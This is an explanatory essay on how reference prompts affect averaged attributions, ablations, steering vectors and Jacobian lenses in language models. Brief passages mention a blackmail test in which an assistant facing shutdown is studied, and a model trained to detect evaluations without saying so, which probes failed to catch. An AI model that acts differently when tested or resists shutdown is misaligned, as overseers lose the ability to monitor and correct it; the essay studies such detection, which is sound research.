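# How the choice of reference prompts shapes averaged attributions and steering directions in language models

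## What is averaged, and why the choice of prompts matters

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Much of the research on language models uses averages. A researcher picks a set of prompts, measures something inside the model on each one, and takes the mean. That mean can be the neutral point against which the researcher explains one particular answer, or a stand-in for a part of the network that the researcher has switched off. It can also be a direction that pushes the model towards some behaviour, or a rule for translating the activity of a middle layer into words. Papers often describe the prompts in no more than a line or two of an appendix. But what the result means depends on them, and two careful teams with different prompts can get different results without either having made a mistake.

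### Tokens, layers and slopes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the numbers that the layers compute along the way are the model's activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum (leaving out some rescaling steps):

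h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector. The term a(k) is the output of layer k's attention block, which brings in information from other token positions. The term m(k) is the output of the same layer's multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one term or add another and let the rest of the model run as usual.

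After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a logit, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a raw score for how likely that token is to come next. Logits are convenient to explain because the difference between two of them measures how strongly the model favours one next token over another.

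Explaining a logit often means finding what would change it. A gradient is the list of slopes of one output with respect to many inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that gradients "quantify how infinitesimal changes in input features impact the model predictions". When there are many outputs, the slopes form a table called the Jacobian, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For example, if the inputs are the numbers in a transformer's residual stream at layer 20 and the outputs are those at the final layer, the Jacobian describes how a small change at layer 20 affects the final layer.

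A function with inputs a and b and outputs u = a·b and v = a + b shows why researchers might average Jacobians over prompts. The Jacobian's row for v is (1, 1) at every input, but its row for u is (b, a), so the effect of a on u is 2 when b is 2 and 0 when b is 0. Transformers have many rows like the one for u, because attention multiplies activations by weights that depend on the context. A slope measured on one prompt therefore describes the model's behavior on that prompt. To describe the model more generally, researchers have to combine slopes from many prompts, usually by taking the mean.

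### Four things to average

Four families of method come up again and again:

- Expected gradients averages attributions over many baselines, a baseline being an input that stands for "feature absent"; for each one, integrated gradients scores the parts of the real input by adding up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to that input.
- Mean ablation averages one component's output over a set of prompts and puts the average in place of the real output, to see what the component was contributing.
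- A steering vector is usually the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average activation on a contrasting set, and researchers add it to the residual stream to change behaviour.
- The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians over a corpus and uses the result to turn a middle-layer activation into a ranked list of tokens.

In every case the researcher chooses a kind of input, the reference distribution, and draws a finite set of examples from it, the reference set. For expected gradients, the reference distribution is usually the data distribution, according to *FRInGe* (2026), but it can be narrower. In *XU-RS* (2026), the reference prompts are medical questions from the training split of MedQA. In ablation, the replacement is either zero or a mean vector (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026), and the mean has to be computed over some set of prompts. *A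 Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between activations on prompts that present the conversation as an evaluation and activations on prompts that present it as real use.

Making these choices is more like wording a question than tuning a setting such as a learning rate. For attribution, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states directly that the baseline determines what the attribution measures.

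### Too few prompts, or the wrong kind

An average over prompts can be inaccurate because the sample is small. The prompts can also be of a different kind from the ones we meant to study, in which case even an accurate average measures the wrong thing. A little notation is enough to distinguish these two problems.

Let g(r) be whatever the researcher measures on prompt r: an attribution, an activation, a Jacobian. Let M(P) be the mean of g over the whole reference distribution P, and let M̂ be the mean over the n prompts that the researcher actually drew from P. Suppose the question at hand really concerns another distribution, Q. Then

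M̂ − M(Q) = [M̂ − M(P)] + [M(P) − M(Q)]

The first bracket is the sampling error, which tends towards zero as n grows. The second bracket is the target dependence, which arises because changing the reference distribution changes the quantity being estimated. This term does not depend on n, so a researcher who draws a million prompts from P will estimate M(P) very precisely, but the difference between M(P) and M(Q) will stay the same.

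The clearest demonstration comes from outside language models. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) used Shapley values to explain the predictions of small decision-tree models with only five features each. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the gap between a prediction and a reference prediction among the input features. In a model that predicted hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day got an average attribution of −10 with 100 randomly drawn references. The 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. Using the full test set as references reduced this sampling error and narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1.

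In Merrick and Taly's loan example, a model scored applicants for risk of default and gave a high-income applicant 0.28, high enough for rejection. They explained that score twice, first against all applications and then against only those the model would accept.

| References | Their average score | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
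| All applications | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The confidence intervals here are under ±0.001, so sampling error does not explain the difference. The applicant's income, credit score and debts seem not to matter against the whole pool, but all three do against the accepted applicants. Part of the change arises because the attributions have to add up to the gap between 0.28 and the average score of the references, and that gap grows from 0.14 to 0.23. But most of the increase goes to the three features that had looked irrelevant. Both rows are correct, but only the second shows what separated the applicant from the people who got a loan.

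A third example is closest to the problem with rare prompts. A model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the dataset. Compared with a small cluster of references with high capital gains, 4.4% of the total, having none lowered this person's score by 0.70. Averaged over all references, the feature's attribution is −0.03, which is 4.4% of −0.70. Merrick and Taly describe the pattern as "washed out in the average". When they instead drew reference values uniformly over the whole input space, nearly every reference had capital gains, and the attribution was −0.79. The same feature, for the same person and model, can therefore look negligible or make up almost the entire explanation, depending on the references.

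Language models show the same split. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a layer at which Jacobian lenses fitted to English text and to Chinese text disagreed on the top token for every prompt. Lenses refitted in the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts.

The number of prompts can matter at least as much as the kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studies methods that pick out a circuit, the small sub-network that seems responsible for some behaviour. These methods score each connection by its average effect over prompts, and the effects vary a lot. In the small model GPT-2, the exact effect of a connection typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. Circuits found from prompts redrawn at random from the same dataset shared on average only 56% of their combined connections,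 compared with 80% when the prompts were paraphrased instead. Redrawing the prompts therefore changed the circuits more than rewording them did, although a paraphrase is only a mild change of distribution.

### A switch that is usually off

A toy model makes the distinction exact. Suppose a network computes

y = s·x

where x is the strength of some feature and s is a context switch that is either 0 or 1. When the switch is on, the feature passes straight through to the output. When it is off, the feature has no effect, however strong it is. The slope of y with respect to x is simply s.

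Suppose the switch is on in 2% of prompts in corpus A and 90% of prompts in corpus B. The test prompt, the one we want to understand, has x = 5 and s = 1, so y = 5.

The mean of s is 0.02 over corpus A and 0.90 over corpus B. Both means are exact, and 0.02 is the one to use for judging how much the feature matters in text like A. A sample of 100 prompts from A might give 0.01 or 0.04 by chance, but as the sample grew, its mean would approach 0.02, not 0.90.

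Every prompt in both corpora has a slope of either 0 or 1, so none has the mean slope of 0.02 or 0.90. An exact mean can describe every case behind it poorly, and this can happen with real data too. In the bike-rental model, the hour of the day had a mean attribution close to zero, yet it had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

The test prompt is ordinary by the standards of corpus B and unusual by those of corpus A. Researchers call an input off-distribution when it is unlike those in the reference distribution, and the toy model shows two things about the term. It means nothing until one names the distribution. And it comes in degrees, since prompts with the switch on do occur in A, only not often enough to move the mean much. (In machine learning the similar phrase "out of distribution" usually refers to the model's training data. A prompt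 can be perfectly familiar to the model from training and still be off-distribution for the few hundred texts that somebody averaged over.)

### Generic text, unusual prompts

The choice of prompts matters because researchers often average over different sorts of prompts from the ones they go on to study. The common practice with average Jacobians is to fit once on ordinary text and then apply the result to prompts of interest, which tend to be rare.

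Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, fitted their lens on a thousand 128-token sequences of text similar to pretraining data. They then used it to read Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail test, in which an AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fitted a lens on only 24 generic reasoning texts, then counted words such as "false" and "bogus" among the lens's top ten tokens to measure whether a model was treating a statement as untrue. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fitted a lens to a base model on 616 generic sequences and applied it without refitting to later versions of that model, so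 both the network and the prompts differed from those used in fitting.

There are decent reasons to average over a generic corpus. One fit can be reused in every later experiment, and the tool stays independent of what it is used to test. *U-Space* (2026) notes that its average Jacobian is computed from neutral, pretraining-like prompts, not from the benchmarks on which it is later used. If a lens were fitted on blackmail transcripts, using it to detect blackmail would be unconvincing. Gurnee and colleagues also average over varied contexts to capture the model's general disposition to put a concept into words, rather than its use of that concept in one context.

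Generic text may resemble corpus A. If a network has switches that turn on mainly when an assistant is threatened, hiding something, or being tested, a few hundred ordinary web pages will contain hardly any examples with those switches on. The toy model cannot show whether real models have many such switches, so that has to be tested on real models.

Checks on corpus size cannot settle it either. Gurnee and colleagues rightly treat the size of the corpus and its distribution as separate questions. They varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000 and saw only modest gains after the first 10. That is good evidence that sampling error is small for the tasks they scored, such as multi-step factual questions and mental arithmetic. To test distribution, they tried restricting the corpus and leaving out certain token positions, and found no meaningful improvement over the default. This is somewhat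 reassuring, but the test is much less thorough than the one on size, and it does not compare ordinary text with text full of threats and deception.

The risk of a misleading reading is clearest when the reading is meant to detect something the model does not state openly. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it detected an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning, which gave them a label for each response. They then tried ten linear probes (simple classifiers that read activations), 22 readouts from a Jacobian lens, and a method in which a second model answers questions about the first one's activations, all built on the original model before the extra training. None recovered the label reliably. The choice of prompts may not explain the failure, since the extra training had also changed the network and some of the probes already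 came from prompts about evaluation. But someone who had run only the lens and found no evaluation words could easily have concluded that the model had not detected the test.

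## Choosing the baseline for integrated and expected gradients

Attribution is a good place to start, because the reference prompts appear in the formula itself. Integrated gradients needs an input x, a baseline x′ and a single number f that the model computes. For a language model, f is usually a logit or the difference between two logits. Feature i then gets the score

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

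The integral is the average slope of f with respect to feature i along the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). Multiplying it by the feature's change from baseline to input gives the feature's contribution. Words are discrete, so for text the method works on embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for its tokens. Each coordinate of each embedding gets a score, and a token's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores.

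The scores satisfy a property known as completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′)

The attributions sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. This property, called completeness, is useful for checking the arithmetic, because software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps and an incorrect sum usually means there were too few. It is a much weaker check on the explanation, since a 200-token prompt has 200 scores and many different sets of scores would give the same sum. Wang and colleagues warn that such axioms, while desirable, may not be enough to produce a meaningful explanation.

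### One product, several explanations

The toy network y = s·x shows how much freedom completeness leaves. Its slope with respect to x is s, its slope with respect to s is x, and both change at a steady rate along the line. The average slopes are therefore just midpoints:

attribution to x = (x − x′)(s + s′)/2

attribution to s = (s − s′)(x + x′)/2

For the test prompt, with x = 5, s = 1 and y = 5, three simple baselines give the following.

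| Baseline (x′, s′) | What it represents | Credit to x | Credit to s | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | No feature, switch off | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| (5, 0) | Same feature, switch off | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | No feature, switch on | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The network outputs 0 on every one of these baselines, so every row passes the completeness check, but the feature gets half, all or none of the credit depending on the baseline. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) propose that an effect arising from an interaction between features should be credited only to those features. This is sensible and would rule out crediting an unrelated third feature, but the baseline would still determine how the credit is split between x and s.

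### Averaging over references

Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with a reference distribution P:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ], with x′ drawn from P and α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

Expected gradients also satisfies completeness, with the average output on the references in place of f(x′). Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* because they wanted to use attributions inside a training loss, where computing a full integral for every reference would have been far too slow. They instead drew one reference and one α and took one gradient per training step, which they found was enough because the noise averages out over many steps.

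Someone explaining one prompt on a finished model has no such steps to average over. In the toy model with baseline (0, 0), a single draw gives 5α to x and another 5α to s, so the two can sum to anything from 0 to 10. The right answer, 5, appears only as the mean of many draws. (The name "expected gradients" sometimes covers less than this. In work on finding circuits, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, sample points on the path to one paired prompt, which estimates ordinary integrated gradients.)

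Suppose the references come from either corpus A, where the switch is on in 2% of prompts, or corpus B, where it is on in 90%. In both corpora, the feature has a mean of 2 and is independent of the switch.

| References | Credit to x | Credit to s | Sum | 5 minus mean output on references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 1.53 | 3.43 | 4.96 | 5 − 0.04 |
| Corpus B | 2.85 | 0.35 | 3.20 | 5 − 1.80 |

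The test prompt stands out from corpus A because its switch is on. That is normal in corpus B, where the prompt stands out for the strength of its feature instead. Both rows use exact means, so the difference between them is due entirely to target dependence.

### What could "absent" mean for a token?

With images, people often use a black picture as the baseline. Text has no obvious equivalent, and researchers have tried several.

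| Baseline | What the attributions explain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | The difference from an input of zero vectors | No text produces such an input |
| Padding tokens | The difference from a row of filler | Models normally ignore padding, so their response to it may mean little |
| Mask tokens | The difference from text with every word hidden | Many models have no trained mask token |
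| Mean embedding | The difference from a blend of the whole vocabulary | The blend is not a word |
| A neutral or paired prompt | What this prompt has that one particular alternative lacks | Someone has to write the alternative, and its tokens have to line up |
| Sampled real prompts | What sets this prompt apart from that kind of text | The cost is higher, and the average mixes many different contrasts |

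Zero embeddings remain common. *Noiser* (2025) uses them for integrated gradients in a comparison of attribution methods for large language models. Other studies rely on software defaults. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the default baseline of Captum, a widely used attribution library. For a related method, it replaces every token ID with 0. The token with ID 0 depends on the vocabulary, so it can be a punctuation mark in one model and an unknown-word marker in another.

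A default baseline can also produce scores that don't address the paper's question. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for the tokens that lead two Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as "Evaluation" rather than "Deployment". It attributes the difference between the two logits, using 50 steps from a zero-embedding baseline, and discards the scores on the classification instructions. These scores describe how a prompt differs from an input of zeros. Readers will probably take them to describe how an evaluation differs from real use, but a set of deployment prompts would be a more natural reference for that comparison. Because the instructions' scores are discarded, the remaining scores also need not add up to the logit difference, so completeness no longer provides even a modest check.

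A zero baseline is hardest to justify for ordinary chat models, which are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that such models never learn to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. That paper's model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position, so its mask token comes to mean "no information here". Autoregressive models have no such trained token to use as a baseline.

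### Tokens that can never get credit

If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula is zero, so the feature gets zero attribution however much the model relies on it. In the standard image example, given by Erion and colleagues, an all-black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution even if the model is recognising a black object.

For text, this matters most when the baseline is a real prompt, because any token that appears in the same position in the input and the baseline gets exactly zero attribution. Sometimes researchers want this. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, keep the start, separator and padding tokens in every baseline so that they receive no credit. But a zero for a shared token only means that the token cannot explain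 the difference in output between the input and the baseline. In the toy model, the baseline (5, 0) gives x no credit, although y would be 0 without x.

A token that is the same in the input and the reference gets no attribution, even if it affects the output. Averaging over varied references mostly removes this problem, because few tokens match in every one. It can return if all the references share a template. For example, if the input and every reference begin with the same system message, that message gets no attribution.

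### Halfway between two words

The formula also uses slopes at points between the baseline and the input, where the embeddings need not correspond to any word. An example is an embedding halfway between "doctor" and a zero vector, or halfway between "doctor" and "Tuesday". The attribution gives the model's slopes on whole prompts of such blends the same weight as its slopes near the real prompt.

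In an example from *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave far too much influence to tokens early in the context and obscured "Columbia", the token that determined the meaning. The paper attributes this to the part of the path near the baseline, which dominates the integral because the gradients there are large, even though the inputs are least like text. It concludes that the method "performs poorly for LLMs". That is a strong conclusion to draw from a zero baseline and one worked example, though the mechanism is plausible and would apply to other prompts.

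With a real prompt as the reference, the path starts from something the model could have read, but the points along the middle are still blends of the reference and input embeddings. Even a trained mask token is of limited help here, because masking hides a token completely, so a half-masked embedding is presumably new to the model.

One way out is to drop the path altogether. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probability of the model's response given the full prompt with its probability when one token's value is left open:

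A = log [ Pr(response | prompt) / Pr(response | prompt with that token unspecified) ]

The prompt keeps its length, and the open position could hold any token in the vocabulary. This avoids blended embeddings and gives "absent" the clear meaning "could have been anything". It is still a choice of reference, and it handles only one position at a time, so a fact that the prompt states twice may get little credit in either place.

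### Comparisons on language models

Few experiments change only the baseline and report numbers for a language model, though many papers mention the problem. The most informative is *XU-RS*, which explains the uncertainty of classifiers that answer multiple-choice medical questions. The classifier gives each answer a lower and an upper probability, and the attributions explain the gap between them, called the width, which runs from 0 to 1.

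For a controlled test, the researchers wrote pairs of questions about fictional diseases. One version included a test result that distinguished between two plausible diagnoses, and the other left it out. In one 205-token question, the test result took up eight tokens. With 128 training prompts as references, those eight tokens received 2.07% of the total attribution, less than the average for an eight-token stretch. With the paired prompt as the reference, they received 52.59%.

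The experiment cannot show whether the paired prompt or the training prompts are the better baseline. After alignment, the two paired prompts differed at only nine positions, so every other token automatically scored zero. The training prompts compared the whole question with other questions, so the disease description, the rules and the answer options could all receive credit too. Nobody knows how much the classifier used the test result, because a later audit found that the order of the answers gave away some of the solutions. The two baselines also produce figures that answer different questions, so it may not make sense to ask which figure is closer to the truth.

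The same experiment revealed a more practical problem. Integrated gradients subtracts embeddings position by position, so the reference must have the same length as the input. The researchers padded the paired prompt, omitted or repeated some of its tokens, and ran it with the original prompt's attention mask and token positions. In one case, adding the test result lowered the width by 0.479 when the classifier processed both prompts normally, but raised it by 0.003 when measured against the prepared reference. The attributions summed to 0.003 with an error of about 0.00001, so they satisfied completeness almost perfectly, but for a comparison the researchers had not intended.

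Across the four pairs tested, preparing the reference shifted the difference by 0.20 to 0.54. The sampled training prompts are also truncated and padded, so they could have the same problem, though *XU-RS* measured it only on the pairs. Checking for it takes little compute, because it only requires running the reference prompt in its normal and prepared forms and comparing the outputs before computing any gradients.

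*XU-RS* also compared how well the attributions added up under a fixed sampling budget. The median error was 0.014 with the paired prompt, 0.065 with training prompts and 0.643 with zero embeddings. An error of 0.643 is very large for a quantity that cannot exceed 1, and is consistent with the erratic gradients near zero that *Jacobian Scopes* describes. The ranking of tokens still barely changed between runs, with a correlation of 0.98 for zero embeddings and higher for the others, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that the attribution values are right. With many more steps and higher numerical precision, the error for the paired prompts fell almost to zero.

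Aghababaei and colleagues found that the choice of baseline made little difference for a classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model. The classifier rates how much a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They compared zero, mask, padding and mean-embedding baselines on 4,735 tweets and sentences from four datasets. To score each baseline, they measured how far the rating moved when they removed the words with the largest attributions, and again when they kept only those words. Mask tokens did slightly but consistently worse than the other baselines. The researchers chose zero embeddings, partly because the classifier rated that baseline closest to neutral.

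This does not really contradict *XU-RS*. All four of these baselines are artificial blanks, whereas the large changes in *XU-RS* came from switching to a different kind of contrast. Averaging scores over thousands of sentences can also hide differences in individual explanations.

The poor result for mask tokens shows that a trained mask token does not guarantee a good baseline. This result is harder to explain, because RoBERTa was trained to fill in masked words and should have learned to represent a missing one well. A sentence made up entirely of masks may have been too different from RoBERTa's training examples, in which only a small share of the words are masked at a time.

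The same study found that GradientSHAP, a close relative of expected gradients, did worse than integrated gradients with a zero baseline. GradientSHAP averages over references, but it also ran in about a tenth of the time (0.047 seconds per text against 0.454), so it probably used far fewer gradient evaluations. Either difference could explain the worse result, so the comparison is not clear evidence against averaging.

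### Should every reference count equally?

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on synthetic tabular data, using 18 measures of whether the attributions found the important features. Expected gradients scored better on 17, which they report as highly significant (p = 0.00007). Most of the differences were small, for example 3.73 against 3.67 on one measure and 0.906 against 0.905 on another. The significance test also treats the measures as independent, although many of them are variations on one another. Averaging over baselines therefore probably helped a little on this data, but this is weak evidence that it would help on text.

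Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, argue against weighting all baselines equally, because some suit a given input better than others and a plain average lets the bad ones dilute the good ones. For each baseline, their method computes integrated gradients, masks features in order of their attributions, and counts how many it must mask before the model's score falls to half. It then weights each baseline in inverse proportion to that count.

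The tests covered seven image models and no text. Weighting improved the result by 27% on average on a deletion test, which measures how fast the model's confidence falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed. The overlap between the attributions and the labelled object improved by 12%. Each image took about 5.7 times as long with weighting.

These results call for caution. The weights favour baselines that do well when features are removed, which is almost what the deletion test measures, so the 12% is the fairer guide. Also, the "expected gradients" that did worse in this comparison averaged over six artificial images (black, white, two plain colours taken from the picture, and two of random noise). The benefit of down-weighting the worst of these may not carry over to real examples sampled to represent the population of interest.

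That second case deserves more suspicion, because reweighting references also changes the reference distribution. If we reweight corpus A so that prompts with the switch on count for half the total, the toy attributions become 2.25 for x and 1.75 for s, the same as for a corpus where the switch is on half the time. This may be a better contrast, but it no longer describes how the prompt differs from text like A. Tran and colleagues also compute new weights for every input, so two inputs get different reference distributions, which makes their attributions hard to compare.

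*FRInGe* defines "no information" by the model's output instead of its input, using as its reference a prediction that gives every class the same probability. Starting from the real image, the method gradually changes the input to bring the model's prediction closer to this reference, and adds up the gradients along the way. This avoids having to decide whether black or grey is more neutral. Completeness then applies to the input the procedure actually reaches, for which the prediction may still not be uniform.

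The evidence again comes only from images, with six ImageNet models and ten rival methods. *FRInGe* beat all ten rivals on five of the six models when scored on how well the size of the attributions matches changes in the model's confidence. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for integrated gradients. BlurIG, which follows a path of progressively blurred images, was the best of the rivals on the simpler insertion and deletion tests. Those tests also removed information by blurring, which *FRInGe* suggests may have favoured BlurIG. Nearly every comparison of baselines has this problem, because scoring a baseline requires a researcher to remove features and choose what to put in their place.

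An even spread of probability over the whole vocabulary would be an odd reference for a language model. Ordinary text would not produce one, and the search for an input that does could easily end in gibberish. *FRInGe* also allows other references, including a tie between two chosen classes. Such a tie seems much more promising for text, where the question is often why the model preferred one token to another.

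*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the baseline for a two-class classifier lie on the decision boundary, where the model gives each class a probability of one half. The baseline should also lie within the data distribution and be the closest such point to the input. Attributions computed from this baseline address what tipped the input to one side of the boundary.

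The toy model shows why neutrality alone is not enough. Suppose the network outputs "yes" whenever y exceeds 2.5. The baselines (2.5, 1) and (5, 0.5) both lie on the boundary, but the first assigns all the attribution to x and the second assigns it all to s. Choosing the closest point would favour something near (5, 0.5), mainly because s has a smaller scale than x. That choice also breaks the requirement to stay within the distribution, because s is a switch that is never half on in the data. Embeddings raise both problems, since distance between them is only a rough guide to meaning and most points between real token embeddings do not correspond to text.

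Morasso and colleagues tested their guidelines on synthetic data with two or three features and on simulated brain images. A nearby boundary point gave only positive attributions, which they count as a success, while a distant one gave a mixture of signs. That standard is debatable, because an input can contain real evidence against the class the model chose. For a language model, the closest practical equivalent would be a real prompt, similar to the one under study, on which the model is nearly undecided between the two tokens. For the Phi-3 classifiers, that would mean explaining a prompt labelled "Evaluation" against similar prompts that the model could almost as easily have labelled "Deployment".

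## Choosing the values that replace an ablated component

Attribution methods change the input and follow the effect through the network. Ablation makes the change inside the network. A researcher switches off one component, such as an attention head (an attention block's output is the sum of several heads), and sees how much the model's output changes:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the output, for example the difference between two logits.
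2. Choose a value to stand in for the component's output.
3. Run the model on the same prompt again with that value in place, so that later layers recompute everything from the altered residual stream.
4. Compare the two outputs, and average the comparison over many prompts.

The reference prompts are used in step 2. A component has no neutral "off" setting. The residual stream is a sum, so if the component's output is set to zero, later layers still use that zero in their computations, and it may be a value that never occurred in training.

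### What to put in the gap

Let a(x) be the component's output on prompt x, and let P be the reference distribution. Researchers mostly choose between five replacements.

| Ablation | Value that replaces a(x) | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the component writes, including its usual average output | Nothing |
| Mean | The average of a(r) over prompts r from P | Whatever varies across P | Whatever is constant across P |
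| Resample | a(r) for one random prompt r from P | Everything specific to x | Whatever all of P shares, plus the details of an unrelated prompt |
| Counterfactual | a(x̃), where x̃ is a prompt written to pair with x | Whatever differs between x and x̃ | Whatever x and x̃ share |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage, on average, over P | Everything specific to x | Whatever fixed information helps most on P |

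Researchers can also combine two of these and use a component's average over many counterfactual prompts, known as the counterfactual mean.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last method in the table. It replaces the component's output with

c* = the value of c that minimises E[L(M(x; a = c), M(x))], with x drawn from P

Here M(x) is the normal model's prediction, M(x; a = c) is its prediction with the component fixed at c, and the loss L measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives c* directly, so gradient descent estimates it, starting from the mean.

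Ablation can be total or partial. In a total ablation, the replacement is independent of the original prompt, as with zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the replacement comes from a paired prompt that shares most of its words with the original, and so still carries a good deal of information about it. Researchers often use counterfactual ablation because it keeps this information.

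### Ablating the switch

In the toy network y = s·x, the test prompt has x = 5 and the switch s = 1, so the output is 5. Ablating s gives the following results.

| Replacement for s | Value | New output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean over corpus A | 0.02 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Mean over corpus B | 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Resample from corpus B | 1 in 90% of draws, otherwise 0 | 5 or 0 | 0 or 5 |
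| Paired prompt with the switch off | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Paired prompt with a different feature and the switch on | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The switch has the same function in every row, but it looks almost useless against corpus B because replacing it with the mean leaves it nine-tenths on. If the switch were on in every reference prompt, the drop would be zero, even though the network outputs nothing without it. Mean ablation therefore makes a component that is active throughout the reference set look unimportant, much as a token that appears in both the input and the baseline gets no attribution.

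Averaging over a whole corpus doesn't remove the problem. If the feature and the switch are independent, the average squared change in the output is

- zero ablation: E[s²] · E[x²]
- mean ablation: Var(s) · E[x²]
- resample ablation: 2 · Var(s) · E[x²]

In corpus B, E[s²] is 0.90 and Var(s) is 0.09, so the switch seems ten times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation. Zero ablation measures how large a component's output is, while mean ablation measures how much it varies. Resampling gives twice the value of mean ablation because the replacement also varies.

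### Names changed, grammar kept

The classic example of a mean designed for one task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The task uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The researchers traced this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

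*Interpretability in the Wild* reports that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. It uses mean ablation instead, which requires choosing the prompts to average over. Every sentence in its indirect object identification task repeats a name, so a mean over those sentences would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit detects.

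So they wrote a second set of sentences from the same templates, with three unrelated names in place of two names and a repeat. The mean over these keeps the grammar but removes the repetition as well as the identity of the names. They also computed a separate mean for each template, because a given token position might hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. (This makes the ablation slightly less than total, since the replacement still depends on the prompt's template.)

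A mean over generic text would have tested how GPT-2 handles the sentence as a whole, whereas the three-name mean isolates how it picks Mary over John. Most web pages have no name, pair of people or gift at any given position, so their mean would have removed the signals that this sentence is about giving something to somebody. A head that only indicates that a name comes next could then have counted as important. The difference between the two results would be due to target dependence, not sampling error.

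The effect would also depend on the output measured. A head that raises the logits of both names equally doesn't change the difference between them, but it can greatly change the probability of "Mary".

Whatever the replacement value, ablating a component can cause only a small drop in performance even if the model normally uses that component, because other components can take over. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads that start copying the name only when the usual heads are ablated.

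### The least harmful constant

According to Li and Janson, a replacement can do damage by deleting information that the model needed. It can also "spoof" the model by inserting false information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive contradictory signals. Only the damage from deletion reflects the component's importance, so they look for the constant that causes the least damage overall.

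No total ablation can have a lower average loss than replacing the component with the best single constant. The expected loss of a random replacement is the average of the losses of the constants it might take, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it.

To see how much the choice of replacement values matters, researchers ablated the attention heads and multilayer perceptron blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on the indirect-object task.

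| Ablation | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

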